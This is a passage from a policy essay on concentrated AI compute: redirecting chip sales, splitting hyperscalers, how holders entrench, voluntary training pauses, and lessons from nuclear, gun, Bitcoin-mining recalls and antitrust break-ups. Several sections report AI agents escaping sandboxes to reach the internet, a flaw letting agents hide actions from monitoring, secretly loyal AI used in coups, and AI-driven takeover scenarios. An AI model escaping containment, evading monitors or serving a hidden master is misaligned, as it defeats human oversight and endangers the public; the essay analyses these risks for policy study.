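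The gigafactories also combine passing control with opening access. Industry-led consortia will build and run the sites, so they will have custody of the chips. Public bodies will buy computing time from them, which gives investors a guaranteed customer and should help attract more than €20 billion of private money. Most of the public funding is to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028. If later governments cut that funding, researchers could lose their time on the machines, but the consortia would keep the chips.

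New owners might also rent all their chips back to a hyperscaler, which would then have as much access as before. They could still choose a different customer when the lease ended, unless they had sold the chips by then. A government that wanted lasting change would therefore have to restrict resale and mergers as well. Corrigan notes that cloud computing may be a natural monopoly, an industry in which one large supplier has lower costs than several small ones, so the market could consolidate again after new companies enter.

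### If chip production stops

A pause on training would not require factories to stop making chips, but a government might stop them anyway to limit how much compute a developer could use if it broke the pause. There would then be no new chip sales to redirect, and the five largest owners would keep their 71% share as long as everyone's chips wore out at the same rate.

If a government redirected sales for one year before production stopped, the five owners' share would stay at about 50%. If it waited until the owners began to abuse their position, and production had stopped by then, it could change who owned compute only by transferring machines already in use.

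Two reasons for keeping compute concentrated are that it makes a pause easier to enforce and that the chips can always be spread out later. These reasons conflict if the pause also stops chip production, because that would remove the way to spread compute without taking anything from existing owners. Limited production might avoid this conflict, since factories that only replaced old chips could still bring the five owners' share down to about 56% in two years. The government would have to let chip factories stay open during the pause, and it would need monitored sites for new owners' chips.

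### Transferring existing machines

Transferring existing machines is the only one of these routes that reduces the current owners' compute. A government would have to transfer 4.2 million of 20 million H100-equivalents to cut the five largest owners' share from 71% to 50%. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, compensation for the chips alone would be roughly $130 billion, though used chips might be worth much less. Redirecting new sales would cut the five owners' share almost as much in a year, without compensation for confiscated chips.

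The government could transfer whole data centres, leaving the chips where they are. The buyer would also get the power supply and cooling, and could hire the existing staff. If a cluster served as collateral for a loan, the lender would have to agree to the transfer or be repaid. Tenants would need to know whether the new owner would honour their contracts.

Moving the chips to other buildings would be slower and riskier. CoreWeave's experience suggests that installation takes between a few weeks and three months when a site is ready, but a new owner without a site might wait two years. The new owner would also need engineers who could run the hardware. CSET notes that supercomputers often have custom designs that make large AI jobs harder to run on them, and a buyer of chips designed by Google or Amazon could have similar trouble.

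Splitting up a company doesn't necessarily spread its compute. Corrigan suggests that governments could use antitrust law to separate the cloud businesses of Google, Amazon and Microsoft from their parent companies. Google's AI developers would then have to rent chips like other developers. But if each cloud business remained whole, three new companies would own the same chips in the same buildings, and the five largest owners could still have 71% of the world's compute. To lower that share, a court or government would have to divide the data centres among several buyers. Corrigan warns that antitrust cases can take so long that the harm is irreparable by the time a judge rules.

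A government that hands its chips to others also has to consider whether it might want them back. If it sold data centres to 20 new owners and kept a register of the chips, a later government could find them. Sending the chips to thousands of small operators would make them hard to recover, which is the problem that supporters of concentration wanted to avoid.

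## How holders of concentrated compute can become hard to dislodge

A legislature can open up concentrated compute only while it can still overrule whoever holds it. Holders could escape its control in ways familiar from other industries, such as reinvesting profits, signing long contracts and lobbying. Other ways would require AI systems that can replace soldiers, officials and researchers more fully than today's can.

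### Revenue that buys more compute

A cloud company rents out its chips, or sells services that run on them, and spends the proceeds on more compute. In *Computational Power and AI*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Vipra and Myers West (2023) pointed out that companies with large investments in hardware also have a reason to keep AI dependent on scale, since bigger models need more of that hardware.

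Reinvestment doesn't by itself increase a holder's share of compute. If everybody's stock of chips doubles each year, everybody's share stays the same. A holder's share rises only if its stock grows faster than everyone else's. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the five largest owners had 1.7 chips for each one elsewhere in early 2024 and 2.4 at the end of 2025, so the ratio grew by a factor of about 1.23 a year. At that rate, their share would rise from 71% to about 87% in five years. If the other owners' stock grew faster instead, and the ratio shrank by the same factor each year, the five largest owners' share would fall to about 46%.

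Investors can also supply money that a company hasn't yet earned. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, the largest such sale in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That money would buy about 2.6 million H100s at the 2025 price of $31,000 each, more than twice what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, though it would leave nothing for buildings or power.

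But Anthropic was already one of the leading developers, and a newcomer could hardly have raised as much. The cycle of revenue and compute probably protects the leading companies from outsiders better than from one another. It doesn't protect them from a legislature willing to tax the revenue or cap ownership.

### Contracts for chips and power

A large buyer can reserve chips and electricity years before delivery, and a newcomer with the same amount of money may then find nothing to buy. In 2023, Vipra and Myers West noted that even Microsoft listed the availability of AI chips, buildable land and predictable energy among the risks in its annual report. They also cited reports that Microsoft was rationing its hardware.

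Suppose all capacity is under five-year contracts, a fifth of which end each year. A government that respects the contracts can open up only 20% of the capacity in the first year, and less if tenants have a right to renew. To move faster, it has to break contracts and probably compensate both sides.

Contracts on existing chips matter less when the stock grows quickly. If they cover every chip in the world today and the stock doubles in a year, they will cover half of next year's stock. Advance orders are the greater obstacle because they commit chips that factories haven't yet made.

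Long contracts can also help challengers. CoreWeave, then a small cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with its H100s as collateral, and has since become one of OpenAI's main suppliers. OpenAI had taken a $10 billion investment from Microsoft largely because it needed chips, but it no longer depends on Microsoft alone. Contracts slow changes in who holds compute, but they expire, and courts can also enforce them against hyperscalers.

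### Lobbying and dependence

A company that can't block a law may still persuade legislators not to pass it. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already lobby against regulation. Their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from it. The companies could also use their AI systems to sway public opinion. Barnett cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

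Dependence can protect a company even if it never lobbies. As businesses, armed forces and households come to rely on its systems, any measure that might interrupt them becomes more disruptive. Investors who paid for data centres expecting continued progress also come to oppose restraint. Governments may depend on the companies for information too, so a legislator might have to ask a company whether it has become too powerful. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* summarises a report which found that the US government increasingly relies on private firms to assess and control powerful AI.

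The companies don't all lobby for the same thing. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law under which a regulator could ban the release of a model it found too dangerous. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Such proposals could also benefit the companies that make them, because large developers can afford audits and licences more easily than small ones. Such a law would restrain how the leading companies use their compute, but might make it harder for others to join them.

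Customers have some influence as long as they can go elsewhere. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski describes a policy Anthropic adopted in 2026 that let it quietly lower the quality of its model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing AI. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make, and he fears a "permissioned frontier" where a few firms decide who may do advanced research. A holder could use such a policy to disadvantage its rivals without their knowing, though in this case public criticism was enough to stop it.

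### AI workers in place of people

Even dictators have always needed many people's help to seize power and keep it, because soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies.

They describe three ways it could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few people inside a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, gaining power until nobody could stop them.

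Compute determines how much AI labour a holder has. If 16 H100s can run one copy of a large model, the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could run nearly 109,000 copies, each working on many tasks at once. A group with a few hundred chips might have an equally good model but could run far fewer copies of it.

Today's AI can't replace an army or a civil service, and people still guard the data centres, repair the machines and run the power stations. A company that tried to defy its government would have to hold these sites against police and soldiers who take the government's orders. The danger grows once governments put AI into their own armed forces and ministries, because AI secretly built to obey a company would give that company control over machines it doesn't own.

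The holder would also need AI that reliably obeys it, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that this is difficult to achieve. When OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments as a test, the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Someone planning a coup could hardly rely on such agents. But companies are trying hard to make AI more obedient, for good reasons, and if they succeed, this obstacle will disappear.

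### A lead that rivals cannot close

AI systems that can do AI research might help their developer build better ones, which would do the research even faster. If the process went far enough, the first developer to start it could get far ahead of everyone else.

Suppose a developer is six months ahead, and automated research lets it make a year's worth of ordinary progress every month. By the time the runner-up reaches the same starting point, the leader has made six years' worth. The runner-up can then speed up too, so it is still six months behind on the calendar. To make its lead permanent, the leader has to use its advantage in those six months to stop the runner-up, for example by sabotaging its data centres or persuading a government to close them. If automation only doubled the speed of research, the leader would be one year's worth of progress ahead, which would probably not be enough.

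Holding more compute makes such a lead more likely. AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to conduct experiments, so a project with ten times the compute can try many more ideas. Rivals with their own chips can at least copy whatever leaks.

So far, leads have been short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Developers nevertheless take the possibility seriously. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, a process called recursive self-improvement, and wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed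 limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement among Amodei's five principles for legislation.

A lead in research might also turn into power slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor at Princeton, Narayanan expects AI to transform society over decades, because organisations, laws and business models change more slowly than AI models. If he is right, rivals and governments would have time to respond. His argument is weaker for hacking and sabotage, where an attacker doesn't need anyone else to adopt a product.

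### Companies, states and single projects

How much these mechanisms can achieve depends on who holds the compute. In *AGI and World Government*, written for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill considers a private company the least likely holder to end up ruling the world. The company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once it becomes too powerful. The company might still escape control if it moved fast enough without alarming the government.

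Compute stays concentrated when a government takes over the company that holds it. MacAskill expects that if a company were first to build AGI, its government would intervene and end up with a hastily arranged project of its own. The government would then hold the chips, and it would probably be harder to dislodge than the company.

No higher authority can take over a state. Voters and courts can restrain it at home, but other countries have to rely on threats. MacAskill suggests they might threaten war, or withhold parts of the chip supply chain, until the leading country shared its model's weights. These threats would work less well against a coalition, which would have more force, face fewer potential enemies and perhaps include the entire supply chain.

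In November 2026, the United States and nine partners agreed to protect AI supply chains together, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Japan and South Korea signed. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, did not sign, and neither did the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the machines for producing them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory still hold up supplies, but both rely on the United States for their defence. The signatories agreed on secure supply, not on a joint AI project, so the coalition MacAskill has in mind does not yet exist.

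In MacAskill's scenario, a project's governing board decides what its AI should obey, and AI progress then gives the project more power than the rest of the world combined. The project could hand power back by publishing the model's weights or giving them to political leaders, but "that would be the project's choice". MacAskill calls the details speculative but says he can't rule the scenario out.

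Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on a single Western project, worry that well before that point, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, because there would be no rival projects. The project could also keep its best systems to itself, because it wouldn't have to sell them to keep up with competitors. And it would grow close to the government, because the President can pay more attention to one project than to several. MacAskill relies on the government to restrain a company, but that check is weaker once the two are partners.

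Hadshar and Davidson think that rules requiring a single project to share its models would be "easier to go back on" than competition, because a company with rivals has to sell good products even if no official requires it. They ask what would make a single project follow the rules once it had enormous power. Competition can also end, because companies can merge or collude, but they need their rivals to agree, while a single project could abandon the rules without anyone's agreement.

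A project run by several governments is harder for outsiders to dislodge but may be easier to restrain from within. MacAskill argues that if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. To do so, they would need real control over the project, not just seats on its board.

These arguments come from a small group. Davidson and Hadshar also wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with one other person, and Forethought published all three works. None of the works is based on an actual case of a company or state using AI to escape control, because there has been none.

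### The case that concentration is brittle

Narayanan and Kapoor object to concentration for a different reason. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, on which Narayanan's talk is based, criticises nonproliferation policies, which limit how many parties can obtain powerful AI. These policies include export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models.

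A 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls nonproliferation, the policy of keeping advanced AI in a few hands, "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". The essay accepts that the policy's main attraction is that governments can more easily watch a handful of developers. But if most applications rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds a weakness in one can exploit it everywhere, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only a few companies' own staff can study the best models closely enough to make them safer. And a society that has relied on keeping AI scarce will be poorly prepared if somebody steals the model weights or a rival state catches up.

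They also expect governments' powers to grow. As training gets cheaper, a government that wants to keep AI scarce has to control more people and more research. Limits on chips might lead to limits on open models, and then to mandatory approval of every release. But their own history includes cases that went the other way. In the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, but court rulings and later executive decisions undid the restrictions.

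This criticism only partly applies to concentrating chip ownership. A few hyperscalers can rent chips to many developers with different models, which avoids dependence on one model but not on a few data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe American export controls on chips as a modest intervention, and doubt that they keep dangerous capabilities scarce for more than a few months, because open models follow so closely behind the leading ones.

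They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents, whatever their source. Most of the measures they propose, such as better defences for hospitals and early warning systems, make sense whether or not compute is concentrated. But they concede that promoting competition and open models might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course on open models or widely distributed chips would mean taking back what others already have, so this advice assumes that distribution can be undone, which is in dispute.

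### Is company influence reversible?

Barnett rates the influence of AI companies as "reversible", his mildest rating, and does not explain the rating separately. He assesses whether companies could stop governments from restraining AI, not whether anyone could take away their compute.

The rating seems fair for companies as they were in 2026. Revenue, contracts and lobbying depend on laws that a legislature can change. Public opinion can turn after an accident, and a government that has ignored the problem for years can still act.

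The rating looks less secure over a longer period. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as "difficult" to reverse, and he marks company influence in his table as worsening the effects of this dependence. A company might use a few years of influence to get its systems into hospitals, ministries and weapons. Voters could later turn against the company and end its influence, but the government would still need its systems.

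Automated research and AI labour could invalidate the rating, which depends on officials being able to give orders that people will carry out. If a company's AI were running much of the government, or had given the company an advantage that the state couldn't match, passing a law would no longer be enough to remove the company's influence. Barnett's list doesn't include a seizure of power by a company or a government, so we can't infer from the rating how reversible he would consider one.

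### Would anyone use the pause?

Keeping chips together makes a pause easier to enforce, but this helps only if somebody decides to impose one. In the earlier example, distributing compute had an expected loss of 8 and concentrating it had an expected loss of 2. If those in charge would impose a needed pause only half the time, the expected loss from distributing falls to 4, and the advantage of concentrating shrinks from 6 to 2. If they would impose it less than a quarter of the time, the advantage disappears.

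A policy change at Anthropic in 2026 gave some evidence of how willing developers are to pause. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI then stopped some of its training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where it was supposed to stay. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых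 мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* counted this as the company's second pause in three months.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Meanwhile, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

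Anthropic followed on 30 November, putting off pretraining its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News also reported that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety work, continued with smaller experiments, and would extend the delay if security wasn't good enough by January.

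Outsiders can't easily check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin, and that the company released new versions of its products in November. It also notes that Anthropic had told investors in its October share prospectus about a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes the company postponed something.

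Both companies gave up some training time, which is more than a pure cynic would predict. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, covered only part of each company's work, and ended or will end when the company itself is satisfied. The developers, not the hyperscalers that own most of their chips, decided to pause. Amodei also thinks voluntary steps are insufficient and says only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

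The US government chose a voluntary agreement instead of such a law. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The one-page document commits the companies to internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee, but the government cannot enforce any of it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of compute, did not sign.

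Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. Progress between governments was slower. In September, the United States and China had discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA reported in mid-November that it was not yet in operation.

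More concentration might make a pause more or less likely. A developer with a long lead can stop for a while without losing it, and Anthropic's revised policy makes such a lead an explicit condition for pausing. Hadshar and Davidson see the same advantage for a country whose single project is far ahead. But they warn that if politicians had merged projects to beat China, slowing down at the crucial time would be harder to defend. China might also respond by merging its own projects, which would shorten the lead.

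### When concentration is just as hard to undo

The entrenchment claim holds to different degrees depending on the type of holder and what AI can do. The next table gives a judgment for each combination, assuming that a state or joint project controls most of the leading compute and that the AI obeys whoever holds it.

| Holder | AI as of 2026 | AI that does most AI research | AI that can also replace soldiers and officials |
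|---|---|---|---|
| One of several competing companies | Overstated | Overstated if its government acts within months | Plausible if the state depends on the company's AI |
| A democratic state | Overstated for its citizens, less so for other countries | Uncertain at home, plausible for other countries | Holds if a few leaders control the AI |
| A single project run by several states | Overstated while members can leave or block decisions | Uncertain | Holds unless several members have independent control |

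Concentrating compute in today's companies is easier to undo than distributing it. Their chips are in known buildings, and a court can give them orders that it could never give an unknown buyer of smuggled chips. Opening up their compute might take years and cost a great deal, but the people who would have to carry out the order still answer to the state.

If AI did most AI research, the main effect would be to shorten the time available to respond. A government that needs two years to pass a law and defend it in court could be too late to stop a company that gains a decisive advantage in six months. A company is less likely to gain such an advantage if its lead is short and it has many rivals, so a policy that reduces the number of competitors also makes this stage more dangerous.

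Once AI can replace the people whose cooperation every ruler has needed, concentrating compute could be harder to undo than distributing it. Scattered chips wear out, and nobody uses all of them for a common purpose. A group that controlled a loyal AI workforce could keep replacing its chips and stop anyone from building a rival. A state or a single project is then more worrying than a company, because there may be nobody left with the power to intervene.

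Nobody knows how to recognise a government's last chance to act against a holder of concentrated compute, and the holder may be the only one able to measure how strong its AI has become.

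## What past recalls and break-ups achieved

No government has yet tried to recall AI chips or divide a hyperscaler's data centres among new owners, but governments have recalled nuclear warheads, reactor fuel and guns, and have broken up companies that once looked impossible to challenge. Four recalls and three cases of concentrated power give some evidence about the recovery chance and the opening chance. None involves anything quite like a chip, so how far each one applies depends on how long the items last, how easily anyone can find or copy them, and whether factories keep making more.

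### Warheads and reactor fuel

Budjeryn (2022), in *Proliferation and Succession*, counts about 29,000 Soviet nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan after the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991. Russia had more than two thirds of them. Ukraine had 1,240 warheads on long-range missiles, about 600 on cruise missiles for its bombers, and about 2,600 shorter-range tactical weapons, which made it the world's third-largest nuclear power. Kazakhstan had 1,410 strategic (long-range) warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*.

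Five years later, Russia had all the weapons. The tactical weapons went back first. *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (1995) records that Soviet forces had started withdrawing them before the collapse, and *The Trilateral Process* (2011) says Moscow had secured the rest by mid-1992. The strategic warheads took longer because the new governments could bargain over them. Under a January 1994 agreement, Russia sent Ukraine 100 tons of fuel for its nuclear power plants, the United States paid Russia $60 million in support, and Ukraine promised to hand over 200 warheads within ten months, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ukraine also received security assurances. Belarus's parliament delayed the country's part for months while it sought guarantees and money for the removal, and Belarus finished only in November 1996.

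The new states had the warheads on their territory but couldn't freely use them. Russia in Global Affairs recounts that the former republics had agreed at the end of 1991 that Russia's president would decide on any launch, with the consent of the other three leaders. In January 1992, American officials told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that Moscow still had tight control over every strategic weapon that could reach the United States. A warhead that its holder can't fire alone is easier to give up, particularly since it earns no money. Whoever has custody of an AI chip can use it and earn money from it every hour. Chips with time-limited licences would be closer to Ukraine's warheads, because their holders would need somebody else's approval to use them fully.

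Such bargains may also be harder to strike now because Russia, one of the states that gave Ukraine the assurances, invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. A government asked to give up its chips in return for promises will probably remember that.

Highly enriched uranium resembles AI chips in another way, which is that its holders wanted it for ordinary work. The Soviet Union and the United States supplied it to other countries as fuel for research reactors, which scientists use for experiments and making medical isotopes. The uranium can also be used in a bomb. In 1999, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed to start returning the Soviet-supplied fuel. *Current Status of the Russian Research Reactor Fuel Return Program* reports that they identified more than 20 reactors in 16 countries, and that the head of the IAEA then wrote to all 16 governments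 to ask whether they were willing to return the fuel.

Most governments that received such requests cooperated, but slowly. Removing more than 700 kilograms from Poland took ten years, according to the non-profit group NTI, and made Poland the 31st country, not counting Taiwan, to give up all its highly enriched uranium. In 2026, officials were still removing fuel from Venezuela. World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela* gives the IAEA's running totals of 111 facilities converted to safer fuel or shut down and more than 6,930 kilograms returned or otherwise disposed of. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had earlier claimed a slightly higher total for its own work, nearly 7,275 kilograms, in *45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium safely removed from Japan*, but that figure included all weapons-usable material. The NNSA said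 this material could have made about 325 weapons. That is one for every 22 kilograms, so recovering 99% of it would still have left enough for three.

Holders of highly enriched uranium agreed to give it up partly because they could keep their reactors running on low-enriched fuel, which supports most of the same research but is no use for a bomb. When Nigeria gave up its uranium, the director of its research centre told NNSA, "We don't want any material that is attractive to terrorists." Some scientists still preferred the old fuel. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2017), Germany's FRM-II was the only sizeable civilian research reactor that a Western country had built to run on highly enriched uranium since the conversion programme began.

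Owners of small clusters might accept a similar exchange if they could use equally good chips in a monitored data centre. But no AI chip is good for research and useless for training a dangerous model, and the mechanisms proposed for limiting what a chip can do are still prototypes. Progress was also slow. Even if officials had dealt with all 111 facilities since 1999, they would have averaged about four a year, whereas a widely distributed stock of chips could occupy tens of thousands of sites. Chips are easier to pack and ship than radioactive fuel, but the world's stock of AI chips has recently more than doubled each year, while the number of reactors that needed this fuel was hardly growing.

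### Guns and Bitcoin machines

Recalls are harder when thousands of private owners are involved than when a few governments are. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania in April 1996, Australia's federal and state governments agreed within two weeks to ban self-loading rifles and shotguns, as well as pump-action shotguns. They gave owners 12 months to surrender these guns for payment. The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) reports that owners handed in about 640,000 guns and received A$304 million, or roughly A$475 a gun. A small, temporary rise in a health levy on incomes funded the payments.

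No other recall here collected so many items from so many people so quickly as Australia's gun recall, but nobody knows what share of the banned guns it collected. Reuter and Mouzos (2003), in *Australia*, report that annual imports before the ban were 40,000 to 70,000 guns, or 1–2% of the national stock. That implies a stock of 3.5 to 4 million, so the 640,000 guns collected would be 16–18% of it. Fox News, in *Australian amnesty nets 57,000 firearms and rocket launcher*, says the scheme removed almost a third. Both shares are calculated from totals that include guns owners could legally keep, so neither measures compliance with the ban. In 2012 a senator asked the Australian Crime Commission how many guns had been eligible, and an official replied that the figure might be "a little elusive" (Australian Crime Commission, *Question No. 10*, 2012). The senator asked because the Commission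 believed that much of the illegal market consisted of guns that owners had neither registered nor surrendered after 1996.

These guns kept turning up. New Hampshire Public Radio (2018) reported that another amnesty in 2017 brought in almost 2,500 automatic and semi-automatic weapons of the kinds banned from 1996, even though owners of unregistered guns risked up to 14 years in prison. The national firearms register that Australia's governments agreed to create in 1996 still did not exist in 2025, according to The Australia Institute's *Australian gun control* (2025). An authority that recalled chips without first having a register could be in the same position decades later, but guns last much longer than chips, so most of its missing chips would have worn out by then.

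Australia also had advantages that a chip recall would lack. It has no land borders, and nearly all its new guns were imported, so customs officers could stop banned models from replacing the surrendered ones. Very few factories make chips, but a government would still have to stop smuggling to control imports this tightly, and a worldwide recall would need many governments to do so at once.

Payment worked better than officials had planned. Owners turned in weapons that were already illegal before 1996, and the states paid for those too. The auditors found at least A$7.5 million in payments that the original law did not cover, including A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon. This is mildly encouraging for chip buybacks, since people holding smuggled chips might also come forward if the authorities paid without asking questions. But Reuter and Mouzos warn that buying back guns can increase demand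 for them, because buyers know they can always sell to the government. Chip smugglers could profit from the same guarantee.

A more serious problem is that the owners who accept the offer may be those least likely to misuse what they hand over. Reuter and Mouzos point out that criminals had seldom used the banned types of gun, so the scheme mostly collected guns that posed little danger, though its main aim was to prevent mass shootings. A chip buyback may likewise first collect chips that most owners could have kept without harm. A university that sells its spare chips to the government, for example, was probably not going to train a dangerous model with them.

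China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest any government has come to shutting down distributed computing. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and earn coins for correct answers. The network's total speed, called its hashrate, is public, but the machines' locations are not, so researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimate them from the internet addresses of miners in large shared pools.

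In June 2021, the Chinese government ordered bitcoin miners to stop. Rauchs (2021) reported in *Geographic shift* that the world's hashrate fell by 38% that month, roughly China's share before the ban, and that mining pools recorded no mining in mainland China in July and August. China's share had already been falling before the ban, from more than 75% in September 2019 (Rauchs, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, 2021).

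In September, China reappeared in the data with 22% of the world's mining. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), miners are unlikely to have built that much hidden capacity in a month. More probably, many had never stopped, but had used foreign servers to disguise their location until they felt safe enough to use local ones. Those who stayed relied on small, scattered sites and on electricity from outside the public grid. The July figures made the ban look like a complete success, when perhaps half of China's mining was still going on. A count of AI chips could be wrong in the same way if it relied on what their holders reported.

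The government then tightened the rules with a notice of 24 September that banned new mining projects, called for existing ones to close faster and barred miners from posing as data centres, according to China Justice Observer. The State Council announced that local governments' success in preventing new mining would count in assessments of their energy saving. Five years later, China's share of world mining has shrunk, but mining there has not stopped. In *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, Philpot (2026) puts the share at 12.2%, still the third largest in the world, and says that enforcement in Xinjiang continues to reduce it. Philpot works for a company that sells services to miners, and his method may differ from Cambridge's.

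Before the ban, the network ran at a little over 194 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second, so China's 38% share was roughly 75. Philpot's estimate for China in 2026 is about 115. If both figures are right, miners in China now do about 50% more computing than when mining was legal, even though their share of the world's total has fallen by two thirds. They probably use fewer machines, since newer ones are much faster.

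The Chinese government made Bitcoin mining illegal but did not collect the machines, and their owners shipped many of them abroad. The global hashrate had nearly recovered by December 2021. An AI pause in one country could likewise lead owners to move their chips abroad, but they would have far fewer places to send them if both the United States and China joined the pause.

Mining is also easier to scatter than AI training. A miner needs little bandwidth and loses nothing by working in a small shed, but training a large model across many sites is difficult and slower. Running a finished model on a few chips is much more like mining. It may be even harder to detect, because someone can use a model at home without contacting anyone, while miners have to contact the network to collect their coins.

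### AT&T and the zaibatsu

AT&T dominated telephone service in the United States until 1984. The Justice Department sued it in 1974, in what American Heritage called the largest antitrust suit in history. AT&T settled in 1982 and agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies. These became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Telephone and Telegraph Divestiture*. AT&T lost about 70% of its book value. In return, it escaped limits that a 1956 settlement had placed on its business.

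The parts then began to merge. Two of the regional companies joined in the 1990s and combined with a third firm in 2000 to form Verizon. Another, Southwestern Bell, bought three of its former sister companies and AT&T itself, then took the AT&T name. By the end of 2006, two corporations had absorbed seven of the eight companies that came out of the break-up. Verizon says a driving force behind its creation was a 1996 federal law meant to increase competition. The mergers left two large national companies competing with each other, rather than restoring the old monopoly.

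The AT&T case took ten years from the lawsuit to the break-up. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year for that long, the chips in use when a suit began would make up only about a thousandth of the stock by the time the company split. The court would have to divide the company as it was by then. Data centres would, however, be easier than the telephone network to split into competing companies. A local telephone company in 1984 owned the only wires to its customers' homes, so the seven new companies were mostly local monopolies. A data centre can serve customers almost anywhere, so dividing a hyperscaler's sites among several companies would create real rivals.

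Japan's zaibatsu were a more difficult target. In each, a single family controlled a group of banks and industrial firms through a holding company, which owned the leading firms, which in turn owned others. After Japan's defeat in 1945, the Allied occupation wanted to dissolve the zaibatsu to democratise the economy and remove the country's capacity for war. On 6 November 1945, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers approved a plan to dissolve the Mitsui, Yasuda, Sumitomo and Mitsubishi holding companies, and told the Japanese government to start immediately (*SCAPIN-244*, 1945). The authorities froze the assets of 1,200 companies and 56 family members and transferred them to a liquidation commission, according to FindLaw's *Zaibatsu and “Keiretsu”*. The commission sold the shares to the public. *Effects of the Deconcentration Measures in Japan* adds that the occupation also restricted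 companies from owning one another's shares and split up some of the largest firms.

Hirai (1997) found that Mitsubishi's holding company tried to keep control during its own liquidation by continuing its management committees informally. This failed because the companies below it were now independent and didn't have to obey. After the occupation ended in 1952, many of the same companies formed looser groups, known as keiretsu, which held small stakes in one another and often relied on the same bank. Japan lifted its ban on pure holding companies in 1997, but the families did not regain their former control. According to 360info, Japanese business dynasties are now less closely tied to politics than those in some other Asian countries.

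The occupation changed who controlled the factories but left most of them where they were. A government that sold off data centres in the same way would have to take away both the old owner's shares and its formal powers, since Mitsubishi's managers gave up only after they lost the legal power to give orders.

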